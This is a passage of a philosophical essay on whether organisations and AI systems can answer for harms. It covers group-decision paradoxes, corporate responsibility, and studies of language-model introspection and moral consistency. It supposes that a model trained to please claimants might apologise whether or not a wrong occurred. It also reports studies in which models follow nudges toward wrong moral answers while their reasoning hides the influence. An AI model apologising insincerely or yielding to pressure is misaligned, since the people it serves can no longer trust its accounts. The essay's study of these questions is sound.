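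| | Unable to send it on time? | Prompt afterwards? | Pay her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's votes are perfectly consistent. But the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

The panel might not notice this until the claimant asks for its reasons. It has decided that she was unable to send the form sooner and that she was prompt afterwards, so it cannot tell her that she should have sent it sooner or that she was slow. Beth and Carl have different reasons for refusing her, but the panel as a whole has no reason.

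To answer her consistently, the panel must either pay her, although two of its three members would refuse, or reject one of the premises, although two of the three accept it. A group that has to answer for its consistency therefore cannot simply adopt the majority view on every question.

A cleverer way of counting votes would not remove the problem. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can do all of the following:

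- accept any combination of votes in which each member is consistent
- treat all the members equally
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers
- settle every question by the same method, looking only at the votes on that question

A group can even adopt a view that every one of its members rejects. In another of Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. The chair calls a vote on each of these premises but not on the conclusion. Each of the three workers rejects a different premise, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. But every premise wins a majority, so the company gives up the rise and buys the guard.

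The husbands and wives of the worst-paid workers then complain that the sacrifice is unfair. Every worker can truthfully reply, "I was against it." Pettit adds that the workers may have been unable to foresee what their procedure would do. He concludes that the complainants can blame only the company.

The example shows that a group can have a position that none of its members hold, but having a position is not enough for the group to be able to answer for it. A simple program could take the votes on the premises and work out the conclusion, and nobody would think that the program could answer the complaint. To answer it, the workers have to look at what the company has committed itself to, ask whether they can defend it, and decide which part to give up. This involves reasoning about the company's position as well as their own.

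The complaint also weakens Pettit's conclusion that only the company is left to blame. Now that the workers know what the procedure can do, they can change it. If they vote to keep it, the complainants can ask each of them why.

### United Airlines Flight 3411

On 9 April 2017, security officers forcibly removed David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, from a United Airlines plane and seriously injured him. United first tried to blame Dao, which drew further indignation and threats of a boycott. The company then apologised, but a communications specialist described the apology as "through-gritted-teeth".

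In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm are most struck by the reaction to United's denial of responsibility. On 10 April, Twitter users mentioned the airline 1.2 million times, and its Facebook interactions rose from about 700 a day to 135,000. These figures do not separate anger about the denial from anger about the removal, which people could watch on video. But the threats and complaints suggest that many people expected an answer from the company and thought it had given them a bad one.

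Morrison and colleagues consider what a company would need in order to be a moral agent. They draw three conditions from Darwall's theory, on which obligations depend on people's authority to make claims on one another. Others must be able to form reactive attitudes towards the company, they must be able to start a dialogue by addressing those attitudes to it, and the company must be able to acknowledge other people's moral authority. They do not claim that any actual company meets all three conditions.

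The requirement of dialogue is harder for a company to meet than for a person. Dao could speak to a flight attendant directly, but he could speak to United only through what Morrison and colleagues call a forum, such as a complaints form, a court or a social media site. Everyone must have access to at least one forum, in person or through a representative. The company must also have a formal process for considering what people say there. If it hires someone to read Twitter but does not require him to pass anything on to those who govern it, people on Twitter are only talking to one another about the company. This explains well how a claimant can speak to several officials and still have nobody to argue with.

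To acknowledge people's authority, a company must give weight to their complaints because they have a right to complain, not just because complaints affect its sales. Morrison and colleagues imagine a charity called ImpactCo, which runs good schools in poor countries. Its managers learn that a staff member has sexually abused children at one of the schools. They recognise that this is a terrible crime, but they weigh justice for the children against the donations they would lose, and cover it up. In ImpactCo's culture, the charity's survival comes first, and most of its members cannot imagine working in any other way.

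ImpactCo is close to the organisation Ladd described. Morrison and colleagues conclude that it lacks what a moral agent needs, because the children's claims can affect its decisions only through its mission. The charity would then be beyond blame, as a psychopath might be, but the managers who hid the crime would not. However, some members may be able to imagine an alternative even if most cannot. If one trustee could tell a meeting that the children are owed justice, and the meeting could vote to call the police, the charity would have the ability a moral agent needs but would be failing to use it.

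Their treatment of secret societies is less plausible. They say that a society nobody has heard of cannot be a moral agent, because nobody can resent it or address it. But a burglar nobody suspects is still a moral agent, even though nobody can address him about the burglary. He could answer if the police found him, and the society's members might be able to do the same.

How a company responds to a complaint may change how we should see the original harm. French suggested in 1984 that if a company learns that it has caused harm and changes nothing, others can reasonably treat what it did as intentional. This is much more plausible as a claim about what the company is willing to let happen again than as a claim about the past, since an accident does not become deliberate because of what someone did later.

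### Whether only the people inside can answer

A sceptic can accept all the facts of the United case and still deny that the company answered anyone, because people wrote the first statement, other people objected to it, and then people wrote an apology.

David Rönnegard and other philosophers take this view. As Morrison and colleagues summarise it, the only choices that matter morally are those individuals make in designing the procedure that combines members' decisions and in accepting its results. In the worker-owned company, for instance, the workers chose the procedure for deciding about the guard and then accepted the result.

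Strudler's scepticism is more limited. He is willing to grant that groups can be agents, but he denies that a large company is one. His main example is Volkswagen, whose engineers, directed by managers, designed devices that made its diesel cars look cleaner in emissions tests than they were on the road. Most employees fitted windscreens, cleaned floors or served lunch, and knew nothing about the devices.

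He compares them to the crew of a ship captured by three pirates, who enslave the crew and agree to sail south. One pirate turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. The pirates may be a group agent that turned the ship, but the crew are not part of it. Similarly, Strudler thinks the group responsible for the emissions fraud consisted of some managers and the engineers they recruited. If "Volkswagen" means only its management, blaming Volkswagen as well adds nothing. If it means everyone who works there, most of them had no part in the fraud.

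Strudler also rejects Pettit's claim that the members of a company commit themselves to living up to what its spokespeople say. He replies that an electrician at Volkswagen has agreed to do wiring in return for pay. She has promised nothing about engines, and would gain nothing by making such a promise. Someone may even work for an arms company because she needs the money, while protesting against it in public.

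Strudler is right about the electrician, but a company's promise can bind it without her. If Volkswagen promises to repair its customers' cars, keeping the promise depends on the people who control the repair budget and run the garages. Strudler accepts that employees recognise some people's authority to "make decisions that bind the organization". Blaming a group also does not have to mean blaming everyone in it. If a chess club invites a speaker and then forgets to meet her at the station, she can blame the club without blaming a member who was on holiday.

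Strudler's claim that blaming the company adds nothing is harder to assess. If everyone involved in the fraud had retired before anyone discovered it, he could still say that they were the wrongdoers. He also thinks victims could receive money from the company's funds without anyone holding the company morally responsible, because shareholders accept this risk when they invest. Similarly, an executor pays a dead man's debts from his estate, and nobody thinks the estate is an agent.

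But a woman who bought one of the cars may want more than money. She may want somebody at Volkswagen to admit that its claims about the car were false, withdraw them and make sure that what it tells customers in future is consistent with that admission. Volkswagen's new managers can do this even though they took no part in the fraud, whereas an executor cannot do it for a dead man, who has no future conduct. The managers would be answering for something other than their own conduct, which is difficult to explain if the complaint can only be about the people who committed the fraud.

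Strudler could reply that the new managers are performing a useful role and that we don't need to suppose the company is an extra agent behind them. He may be right, and there may also be a practical reason to prefer his view. Efforts to get companies to meet moral responsibilities are called *corporate social responsibility*. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* attributes the weakness of these efforts to the mistake of treating companies as moral agents, and recommends treating corporate social responsibility as a political goal instead. But political control and moral criticism are compatible. A government can regulate a company's emissions while the company's customers demand an explanation.

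### Speaking for an organisation or in its place

Suppose the claimant telephones office B, and a spokeswoman tells her that the deadline was unfair to people in hospital. If the claims panel never hears about the call and keeps refusing hospital patients, the office itself has not replied to the claimant. The spokeswoman may have been kind and even correct, but she gave only her own opinion.

If the spokeswoman's admission had required the panel to reopen the case, she would have answered for the office, even if she privately thought the deadline was fine. Other patients could then quote the admission when they applied, and it would still count after she left the job.

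If the claimant raises an objection that the prepared statement does not cover, the spokeswoman must also have the authority to take it to people who can consider it and to come back with a reply. Otherwise she can only deliver the statement, as a recording could.

Morrison and colleagues offer Coca-Cola as a possible real example. In 2015, critics attacked the company's approach to scientific research on obesity. Its chief executive, Muhtar Kent, admitted fault and promised more openness and changes to how the company was run. Kent had the authority to commit the company, but whether he answered for Coca-Cola or only calmed its critics depends partly on whether those commitments guided what others at the company did later.

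An organisation still needs people who understand the criticism. Morrison and colleagues think that a company can consider a complaint from the complainant's point of view only because its members can and its procedures combine what they see. They add that a diverse board might do this better than any one person, since its members can correct one another's biases. On this account, the sceptics are right that people do the understanding. That doesn't make the answer theirs alone, because the procedures determine which of their judgments become the company's position and who has to act on it.

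If we gave office A a spokeswoman, she could understand the claimant's complaint and fully agree with it. But nothing she said could change the rule book, so she could only speak in its place. In office B, she could speak for an office whose panel was able to consider what she told it. If a program then replaced the panel, she could still type in the complaint and read out the reply. But the arguments about companies would not show that the office she spoke for could answer, because they all concern companies with people inside who can see what is wrong.

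## Responsibility without agency

If a program replaces the people on office B's panel, perhaps nothing in the office can see that a refusal is unfair. Most philosophers who write about companies would conclude that the office is not morally responsible for refusing anyone. Dempsey thinks that the defenders and the critics of corporate responsibility both wrongly assume that only moral agents can be morally responsible. On his view, it is enough for a company to be a "morally significant system", meaning a non-agential system that moral agents created.

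The idea is most attractive where harm occurs although nobody behaved badly. Suppose an office has three desks. The enquiries desk advises hospital patients not to claim until they have a stamped certificate from the hospital, because incomplete forms cause delays. The certificates desk takes five weeks to check each certificate with the hospital before stamping it. The claims desk refuses any form that arrives after 28 days. Each rule is sensible, and no clerk knows the other desks' rules. Together, the rules ensure that the office refuses every patient who takes its advice. A patient who loses her money this way seems to have a complaint against the office, even though every clerk treated her well.

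In his doctoral thesis, Dempsey applies non-agential responsibility to organisations whose complex structures mediate what the people in them do. He bases this responsibility on desert, as accounts of individual responsibility typically do, so he is claiming that an organisation can deserve blame, not merely that blaming it would be useful. This view is bold because we usually explain what people deserve by what they knew, wanted or chose, and a non-agential system does none of these things.

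Conclusions about the three desks also do not readily extend to office A. Being created by moral agents is not enough to make a system responsible, since moral agents also create parking meters. A fully automated office A also lacks the moral agents who work inside the organisations in Dempsey's thesis.

### Plans without states of mind

Radtke (2019), in *Personhood, Collective Intention and Corporate Moral Responsibility*, also argues that companies can be responsible without being agents. Radtke distinguishes two views of a company's intentions. On the "state-of-mind" view, a company must resemble a person closely enough to have intentions as people do. On the "course-of-action" view, which Radtke prefers, we look at what the company plans, what it does and what happens as a result.

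Radtke's case study is the financial crisis of 2007–08. A bank might pay its staff to sell as many mortgages as possible, stop checking borrowers' incomes and sell the loans to investors before they go bad. On the course-of-action view, we can hold the bank responsible for this plan without deciding whether a bank can have a mind.

Radtke calls companies "non-agential intentional systems" but also "conversable members of the moral community". This is closer to Pettit's view than it sounds. Pettit counts even the bottle robot as an agent, so he would also count a bank that makes plans, carries them out and discusses them with its critics. Radtke and Pettit may disagree mainly about whether the word "agent" implies states of mind. Office A is further from being an agent than such a bank, since it may have no plans and nobody can converse with it.

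### The landmine in the field

Someone could accept that systems without agency matter morally but deny that they are responsible for anything. Johnson argues in *Computer systems* that computers are "moral entities" but not moral agents. She describes artifacts as things that turn an input into an output, which describes office A well. A search engine does this when someone types a word, and a landmine does when someone steps on it.

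In Johnson's example, a landmine explodes years after a battle and kills a child playing in a field. The designer and the soldiers who buried the mine are far away, and none of them meant to kill that child. But Johnson thinks it would be wrong to treat the explosion like a natural event, because people designed the mine to explode under pressure and chose to put it there. On her account, the designer, the mine and the soldiers all contribute to what happens, and we can morally evaluate any of them.

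She says the same about a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods. Eventually neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it works. In Johnson's view, this means that the designer and the user took a risk with something they did not fully understand, but it does not make the program a moral agent.

Johnson stresses that computers are not moral agents because they have no "intending to act". John and Jack might have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and both might have a gun within reach, but only John forms the intention to shoot her. Johnson attributes this difference to human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. Behdadi and Munthe reply that this leaves human moral agency open to the standard objections to free will. If ordinary causes completely explained John's intention, her argument would exclude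 him from moral agency as well as the computer.

Her point about the landmine still holds despite this objection. Whatever we think about free will, the mine differs from a rock because people made it to do what it did. Brey (2014) uses a broader category, "moral factors", for any part of a network of people and things that has moral implications. The category can include natural objects, so a rock that blocked the road to a hospital might qualify. But nobody would blame the rock, and Johnson's account gives us no reason to blame the mine.

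### Four things "responsible" might mean

Someone who calls a system responsible might mean that it caused harm, that it is faulty, that it owes repair or that it is answerable. We can ask about each separately. In *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Collins similarly asks which kinds of group can have causal, moral or prospective responsibility.

A system can cause harm without being an agent. The mine caused the child's death, and office A's rules caused the claimant to lose her money, although people helped to cause both.

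A system can also be faulty, by its maker's standard or by a moral one. The mine that killed the child worked as its maker intended, but it violated the moral standard that there ought not to be a thing in a field that kills whoever steps on it. Sellars called this kind of standard an ought-to-be. The three desks also work as their managers intended, and an inspector who visited them one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in how their rules combine. An organisation can therefore have a serious moral fault that is not a fault in any of its members, which gives Dempsey's view some of its appeal.

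People sometimes owe repair without being at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an arrangement, discussed by Feinberg, in which a whole group is liable for what a few members did, usually because the group has strong solidarity. For example, a family might pay for a window that one of the children broke.

The law can also hold organisations liable. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that institutions are legal persons, which can have legal duties and liabilities, but no legal system gives AI systems this status. A parliament could change that. It could give office A a bank account and have the office automatically compensate anyone a court found it had refused unfairly.

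The claimant would then get her money from office A. But if only something that can comply with obligations can have them, the people who controlled the account would have the moral duty to make sure she got it.

No parliament could make office A answerable in the same way, because no law could enable it to consider whether a complaint was right.

### Who receives the blame

If office A cannot consider a demand, people who blame it may really be addressing whoever set it up. Porter argues that when people delegate a task to an autonomous system, responsibility for what it does traces back to them, even if they no longer control it or know what it is doing. They are also blameworthy if their purpose in delegating did not justify the risk.

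*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about public offices. It compares AI systems to the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of a bureaucracy, which increase what officials can do but take over none of their responsibility.

This works well for office A, because somebody chose the 28-day deadline, but less well for the three desks, because nobody chose the result. Dempsey's defenders could say only the office is left to hold responsible. But Bhargava and Velasquez deny that a bad outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility that must go to someone. On their view, a patient could lose her money unfairly without anyone being to blame. Once a manager discovers how the rules combine, though, he is to blame if he leaves them unchanged and the office refuses another patient.

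Dempsey does not want organisations to shield their members. He thinks responsibility at the level of the organisation brings out distinct standards for judging the individuals in it. For instance, we might criticise an enquiries clerk because she followed her own desk's rules but never asked what happened to the patients she advised. This could be a fair criticism of the clerk, but it is not a criticism of the organisation.

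Excuses are a further problem for non-agential responsibility. Bhargava and Velasquez object that theories of corporate responsibility leave no room for a company to do something bad and be excused. They consider an example from Shoemaker, in which a group votes to do wrong because someone will otherwise kill one of its members. That group could have an excuse because it decided under threat, but a non-agential system makes no decisions.

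Suppose a flood destroys the office's records, and the office wrongly refuses some patients as a result. We would want to excuse the office, presumably because the flood caused the refusals and the way the office works did not. But this only means that the office was not faulty. If a non-agential system is responsible for harm exactly when a fault in it caused the harm, then calling it "responsible" adds nothing to calling it faulty.

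To test whether anything more is involved, suppose everyone connected with office A has died, but its computers keep refusing hospital patients' claims. The office still causes harm, its deadline is still unfair, and a court could still take money from its account. It is hard to see what we would gain by adding that the office deserves blame. The claimants need somebody who can change the rule or switch off the computers.

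Dempsey could reply that his account was meant only for organisations with people in them, which is a reasonable limit. But if an office is no longer responsible once the people are gone, it becomes more plausible that blaming the office was a way of addressing the people in it.

### Blame without responsibility

The philosopher Luis Cheng-Guajardo holds almost the opposite of Dempsey's position. He thinks companies are autonomous agents and we can be justified in blaming them as responsible agents, but he doesn't think they are morally responsible for anything they do. He excludes them from the moral community because he wants to explain how they can act autonomously while preserving what is distinctively valuable about human life.

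There could be reasons to blame something that is not responsible, even if it does not deserve the blame. Salviato argues on instrumental grounds for treating companies as morally responsible but, unlike Cheng-Guajardo, denies that they have genuine agency. For example, a boycott might make a company recall a dangerous heater, whether or not it deserved the boycott.

In general, good results are not enough to justify blame. Some philosophers defend holding machines responsible, without treating them as moral agents, because doing so would serve social goals. Behdadi and Munthe, who describe this view, ask whether we should then hold infants responsible whenever that would be socially valuable. We clearly should not, because it would be unfair to the infants. Perhaps nobody can be unfair to a company, but blaming or punishing one can still be unfair to the people in it. John Hasnas accepts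 that punishing companies makes managers supervise their staff better, but objects that collective punishment is unjust even when it works.

A machine has no members who could suffer unfairly, but it also has none to deter. Bhargava and Velasquez allow that criticising a machine may lead its maker to redesign it, but they distinguish criticising how a device works from holding it morally responsible. They ask whether holding a self-driving car responsible for killing someone would mean infecting it with a virus, which they think would be about as productive as shooting arrows into the sky after a tornado.

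Cheng-Guajardo's view would also give the claimant less than she wants. If the office is outside the moral community, she may be justified in blaming it, but it does not owe her an answer.

### Deciding on roles first

Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, instead of asking whether machines are moral agents. They think people in this debate use so many different concepts of moral agency that they often disagree less than they suppose.

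For office C, this would mean asking whether the language model may refuse a claim before an official has read it, whether it may promise a payment that the office must then make, and whom claimants can call when it makes a mistake. Managers have to settle these questions anyway, and they can learn a lot from how often the model is wrong and how its mistakes harm claimants.

Sven Nyholm suggests that machines could share agency and responsibility with the people they work with. John Sullins compares machines to dogs that people breed and train for particular tasks. Behdadi and Munthe think a child may be a better comparison for very advanced machines that learn and develop, because we change our view of children's responsibility as they grow up.

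They also recommend erring on the side of treating too many things as moral agents, to avoid excluding real ones. This may not be the cautious choice for a benefits office. If claimants had to complain to office C and it turned out not to be a moral agent, they would get no answer from it, and officials might no longer feel obliged to give one.

Managers can decide who checks claims and who pays compensation without a theory of agency. They can also give office C the job of answering complaints, but the assignment does not make office C able to answer them. Whether a claimant gets an answer depends on what office C can do.

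Behdadi and Munthe also describe a "demarcation problem": a test for moral agency may be unable to exclude all machines without also excluding some people who ought to be included. The problem is most serious for those who think that only moral agents can have moral status.

### Companies as a model for machines

Several writers on robots have used companies to argue that machines could be responsible. Gabriel Hallevy, for example, argued that criminal law already applies to companies, which are abstract, so it would be unreasonable not to apply it to machines, which simulate human attributes much better. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that companies consist of agents and act through them, whereas machines do neither.

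They imagine a racist programmer who writes a program for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs. The program carries on as before. But a racist company would change if everyone in it gave up their racist beliefs, because they would start to remove its racist policies.

This contrast is real but less sharp than they suggest. The clerks at the three desks have no prejudice against hospital patients, but their office will keep refusing these patients until somebody notices the problem. An organisation's rules can produce results that its members would reject, much as the mortgage program does, but the organisation has the advantage of containing people who could notice.

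Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that a company nearly always has an excuse when its members are responsible for a bad act, because it could only do what they made it do. They compare the company to someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered. A machine would not have this excuse, since it does not act through other agents.

The comparison does not fit companies, because the neuroscientist is an outsider who takes over another person's mind, whereas members who follow a company's procedures are part of how it makes decisions. Their role is more like that of a clerk's brain cells, and we would not excuse a clerk for refusing a claim because her brain cells made her do it.

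When no member is responsible, Bhargava and Velasquez say, we need to know how the company's own intentions brought about the act. They give the example of a mafia boss who plans to murder a rival. Before he can act, his toddler mistakes a real gun for a toy and shoots the rival. The boss wanted the man dead, but he did not murder him. This is a reasonable demand for theories on which companies have intentions. Dempsey instead has to explain what, beyond causation, could connect a system to a wrong if the system has no intentions at all.

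*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) avoids most of these objections because its comparison of machines to companies does not depend on companies being morally responsible. It considers whether we have good grounds for explaining what each does in terms of choices. Economists explain firms as agents that choose whatever brings the most profit. The paper concludes that if explanations of this kind also work for an AI system, the system can have free will in a practically relevant sense. It treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Office A seems to lack even free will in this sense, because we can explain its refusals without supposing that it chooses anything.

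## Language models and the argument that they cannot answer

Keshet thinks we can also explain everything office C does without supposing that it chooses anything. Its language model writes thoughtful letters, but on Keshet's view nothing in the office stands behind them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency.
2. Nothing has this kind of agency unless it has intrinsic intentionality and can regard its actions as its own.
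3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have no intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

In Keshet's sense, an agent bears commitments if its actions express a stance that it can defend or take back. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend expresses a commitment, though a bad one, while someone who hurts a friend while having an epileptic seizure does not.

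Philosophers use the word "intentionality" to mean being about something. When a woman looks into a yard and thinks "there's a dog", her thought is about a dog, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people use thermometers to find out the temperature. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls the woman's kind of intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's kind derived.

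Keshet argues from how language models work that they have only the thermometer's kind. The random draw that picks each next word makes replies vary, but it doesn't make any of them the model's own. Keshet also relies on Searle's Chinese Room and on Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", the problem that a system cannot connect words with things if it learns them only from their relations to other words. Models that process images have some connection with things, but Keshet considers it weak, because text still dominates and the models often describe things that aren't there. Models that write out their reasoning first may produce several answers and keep the most frequent, but Keshet thinks they still don't recognise one answer as better supported than another.

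Keshet replies to four objections. One draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. According to this objection, if the strategy works, perhaps the system really is an agent. Keshet answers that the stance describes how people anticipate behaviour and leaves open whether anything means something to the system. People adopt the stance very easily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that viewers of a classic animation of moving triangles and other shapes saw pursuit, conflict and fear.

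Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a machine could have one. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That is true, but functionalists also care about what happens between the input and the output, so they can agree that Ned Block's machine, which looks up stored conversations, does not think.

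Compatibilists hold that free will requires responsiveness to reasons and is consistent with determinism. Keshet accepts this but says that models fail the test, because statistical correlations govern what they do. The remaining objection is that models already produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model might say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

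### What the argument takes for granted

Keshet can fairly call the need for commitment-bearing agency a widely shared view, although Dempsey would reject it. The conclusion follows without the premise about free will, so the argument depends mostly on what Keshet says about intentionality and ownership.

Keshet supports the claim that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality more with examples than with argument. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she is committed to, can tell whether she has kept it and can admit it if she hasn't. Perhaps these abilities make her intentionality intrinsic. If so, we should test models for them. If not, we need another way to tell which systems have intrinsic intentionality. Keshet stays neutral about what it ultimately consists in and does not supply such a test.

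The claim that language models cannot answer moral criticism rests largely on a description of their arithmetic and training. But "statistical correlations" and "reasons" may describe the same process at different levels, just as an account of a clerk's brain activity and an account of the clerk's reasons may. Keshet's reply to the compatibilist therefore assumes what it needs to show.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton makes a similar complaint about theories of language that exclude models by definition. Leighton thinks models respond to norms but do not own them. A model responds to a norm when, for example, it corrects itself after a user points out an error. To own the norm, it would have to treat its claims as commitments for which others can hold it accountable. Leighton agrees with Keshet about responsibility but does not treat everything a model writes as mere imitation of language.

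Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a conclusion like Keshet's from a moral starting point. A cooperative speaker respects her listener, in the sense that she takes the listener's aims into account when deciding what to say. If someone shows us this respect in a joint activity, we owe it in return. We owe language models no such respect, so they cannot have any for us. Almotahari infers that they cannot assert anything, where asserting means giving one's word. If that is right, office C is probably not promising anything either when it says it will do better.

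The argument is only as strong as our confidence that we owe models nothing, and anyone who is unsure whether models can respect us should be unsure whether we owe them anything. Semler would also question the inference that we owe something to models if they can respect us, since Semler thinks there could be a moral agent whom nobody could wrong.

### Training after text prediction

According to Keshet, developers train models to predict the next word in human writing, and the random draw happens only when the finished model is in use. This describes only the first stage of training for most current models. As Almotahari notes, developers then adjust them by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers using the same random draw. A scoring procedure rates them, for example on whether people prefer them or whether a calculation is correct, and the training makes high-scoring answers more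 likely.

Keshet argues that the training objective contains only regularities in language use, so the resulting competence must be pattern recognition. This argument does not apply to a model rewarded during training for correct calculations, because whether a calculation is correct does not depend on how people usually write.

But reinforcement does not give a model commitments. A model that earned high scores for pleasing claimants might learn to apologise whether or not the office had wronged them, much as Kant's shopkeeper charged fair prices because it was good for business. We cannot tell from either stage of training what a finished model responds to, so we have to examine the model.

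When the manager admitted that his deadline was unfair, the reason he gave was the one that had changed his mind. We would expect him to give way to a good objection but not to nagging, and to say the same thing next week. Researchers have looked for something like each of these three features in language models.

### Whether the stated reason made the difference

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, could report what drove their choices. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, the experimenters invented preferences for a set of characters. They gave each character five random weights, which set how much the character cared about five features of the options. They then trained the models on 5,000 choices that fitted these weights, but never showed the models the weights.

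In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each feature. These reports correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For models without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not have supplied the answers. After a second round of training, on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice not in those examples. For preferences that nobody had deliberately given the models, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

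This is better evidence than a well-written explanation would be. Smith and Vickers's worry about imitation applies to almost anything a model writes about its reasons, but a model cannot copy random weights from human writing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a different doubt, that the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieves without monitoring its decisions. Similarly, a clerk could report that she is strict about late forms because she read it in her appraisals, even if she noticed nothing while deciding.

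*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar experiment that also examined the networks' internal workings. Models that reported accurately used more similar parts of the network for deciding and reporting than models that reported inaccurately. This makes it somewhat less likely that the reports came from a separate stored fact. But the preferences in the experiment were simple weighted sums, and a judgment about what a sick claimant is due may not take that form.

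A more direct test is to ask a model which change to the facts would reverse its answer, then make that change and check whether the answer reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) did this and found that each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the change reversed the answer. If office C wrote that the hospital stay was decisive, we could remove the stay from the letter and check whether the office's answer changed.

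A reason that made the difference can still be the wrong kind of reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the grounds that people and models gave for moral verdicts, including verdicts on excuses for not doing a duty. Suppose someone promised to feed her neighbour's cat but says she needn't because the neighbour's house is blue. The natural criticism is that the colour of the house has nothing to do with the promise. For excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, 37.9% of the time. Models most often chose "morally wrong", at 57.0% for leading commercial models and 55.8% for open ones. The models often reached the same verdict as people but missed how the excuse was supposed to bear on the duty.

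*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' justifications by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. All the justifications fell into the top two stages, which appeal to general principles. The stage did not determine whether a model chose to break a rule, which depended mainly on the dilemma. But the same principle can require breaking a promise in one case and keeping it in another, so this result is weaker evidence than it may seem that the justifications are empty talk.

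### Pressure and good objections

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) gave nine models moral questions with a nudge, such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think. Some nudges pointed to the right answer and others to the wrong one. The experimenters then added a prompt that made the models less compliant.

| | Followed a nudge to the wrong answer | Followed a nudge to the right answer |
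|---|---|---|
| Without the added prompt | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| With the added prompt | 16.3% | 17.2% |

The prompt made the models less likely to change their answers but not significantly better at judging when to change them. On factual questions, a model often reasoned its way to the correct answer and then gave the other one, which a reader could notice. On moral questions, the nudge usually affected the reasoning itself (81.6% of the classified cases), so the reply read like a considered judgment and the influence was harder to notice.

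Models do not simply side with whoever is talking to them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the models blamed nobody. The experimenters then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four switched to blaming him. Over all the dilemmas, the models mostly kept their verdicts. Small persuasive additions like this changed 10.8% of them, compared with 8.3% when the experimenters only repeated the question.

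A nudge is not an objection, so to learn whether office C responds to good objections, we could compare its responses to two letters contesting its refusal. One would explain that the claimant was unconscious until day 30. The other would be equally long and indignant but complain about the colour of the form. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call for tests of moral reasoning of this general kind, since a verdict alone shows little about how a model reached it.

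### The same view in another conversation

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. 404 Media explains their work with the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Many language models answer no when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether the person should stay on the call.

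They compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more biased towards inaction than people were. They confirmed this with 474 more participants and found that most of the models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the question was reworded. Both biases reappeared when the models were compared with another 491 people on everyday dilemmas.

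Models can also be inconsistent when the wording stays the same. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley and sacrifice one person to save others. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7%, and otherwise avoided answering. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, said yes 99.2% of the time.

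Results like these seem to support Keshet's picture of a system with no stance of its own. But the models may have views that the format of the question distorts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that verdicts could shift when they only relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, investigated this with ten newer models, twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a position on the page, so Huang varied the three separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a bias of −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible bias. Nearly all of it came from the word (−0.70) and the position (−0.21). GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the usual test, but when Huang balanced the wording, it favoured whichever verdict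 was affirmative by 0.42.

Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, using many differently worded questions, each answered separately. The ratings agreed well, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the models stated a decision in their own words and other models classified it, the result closely matched the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. So these models had fairly stable positions on the dilemmas, though forcing them to answer yes or no often obscured this.

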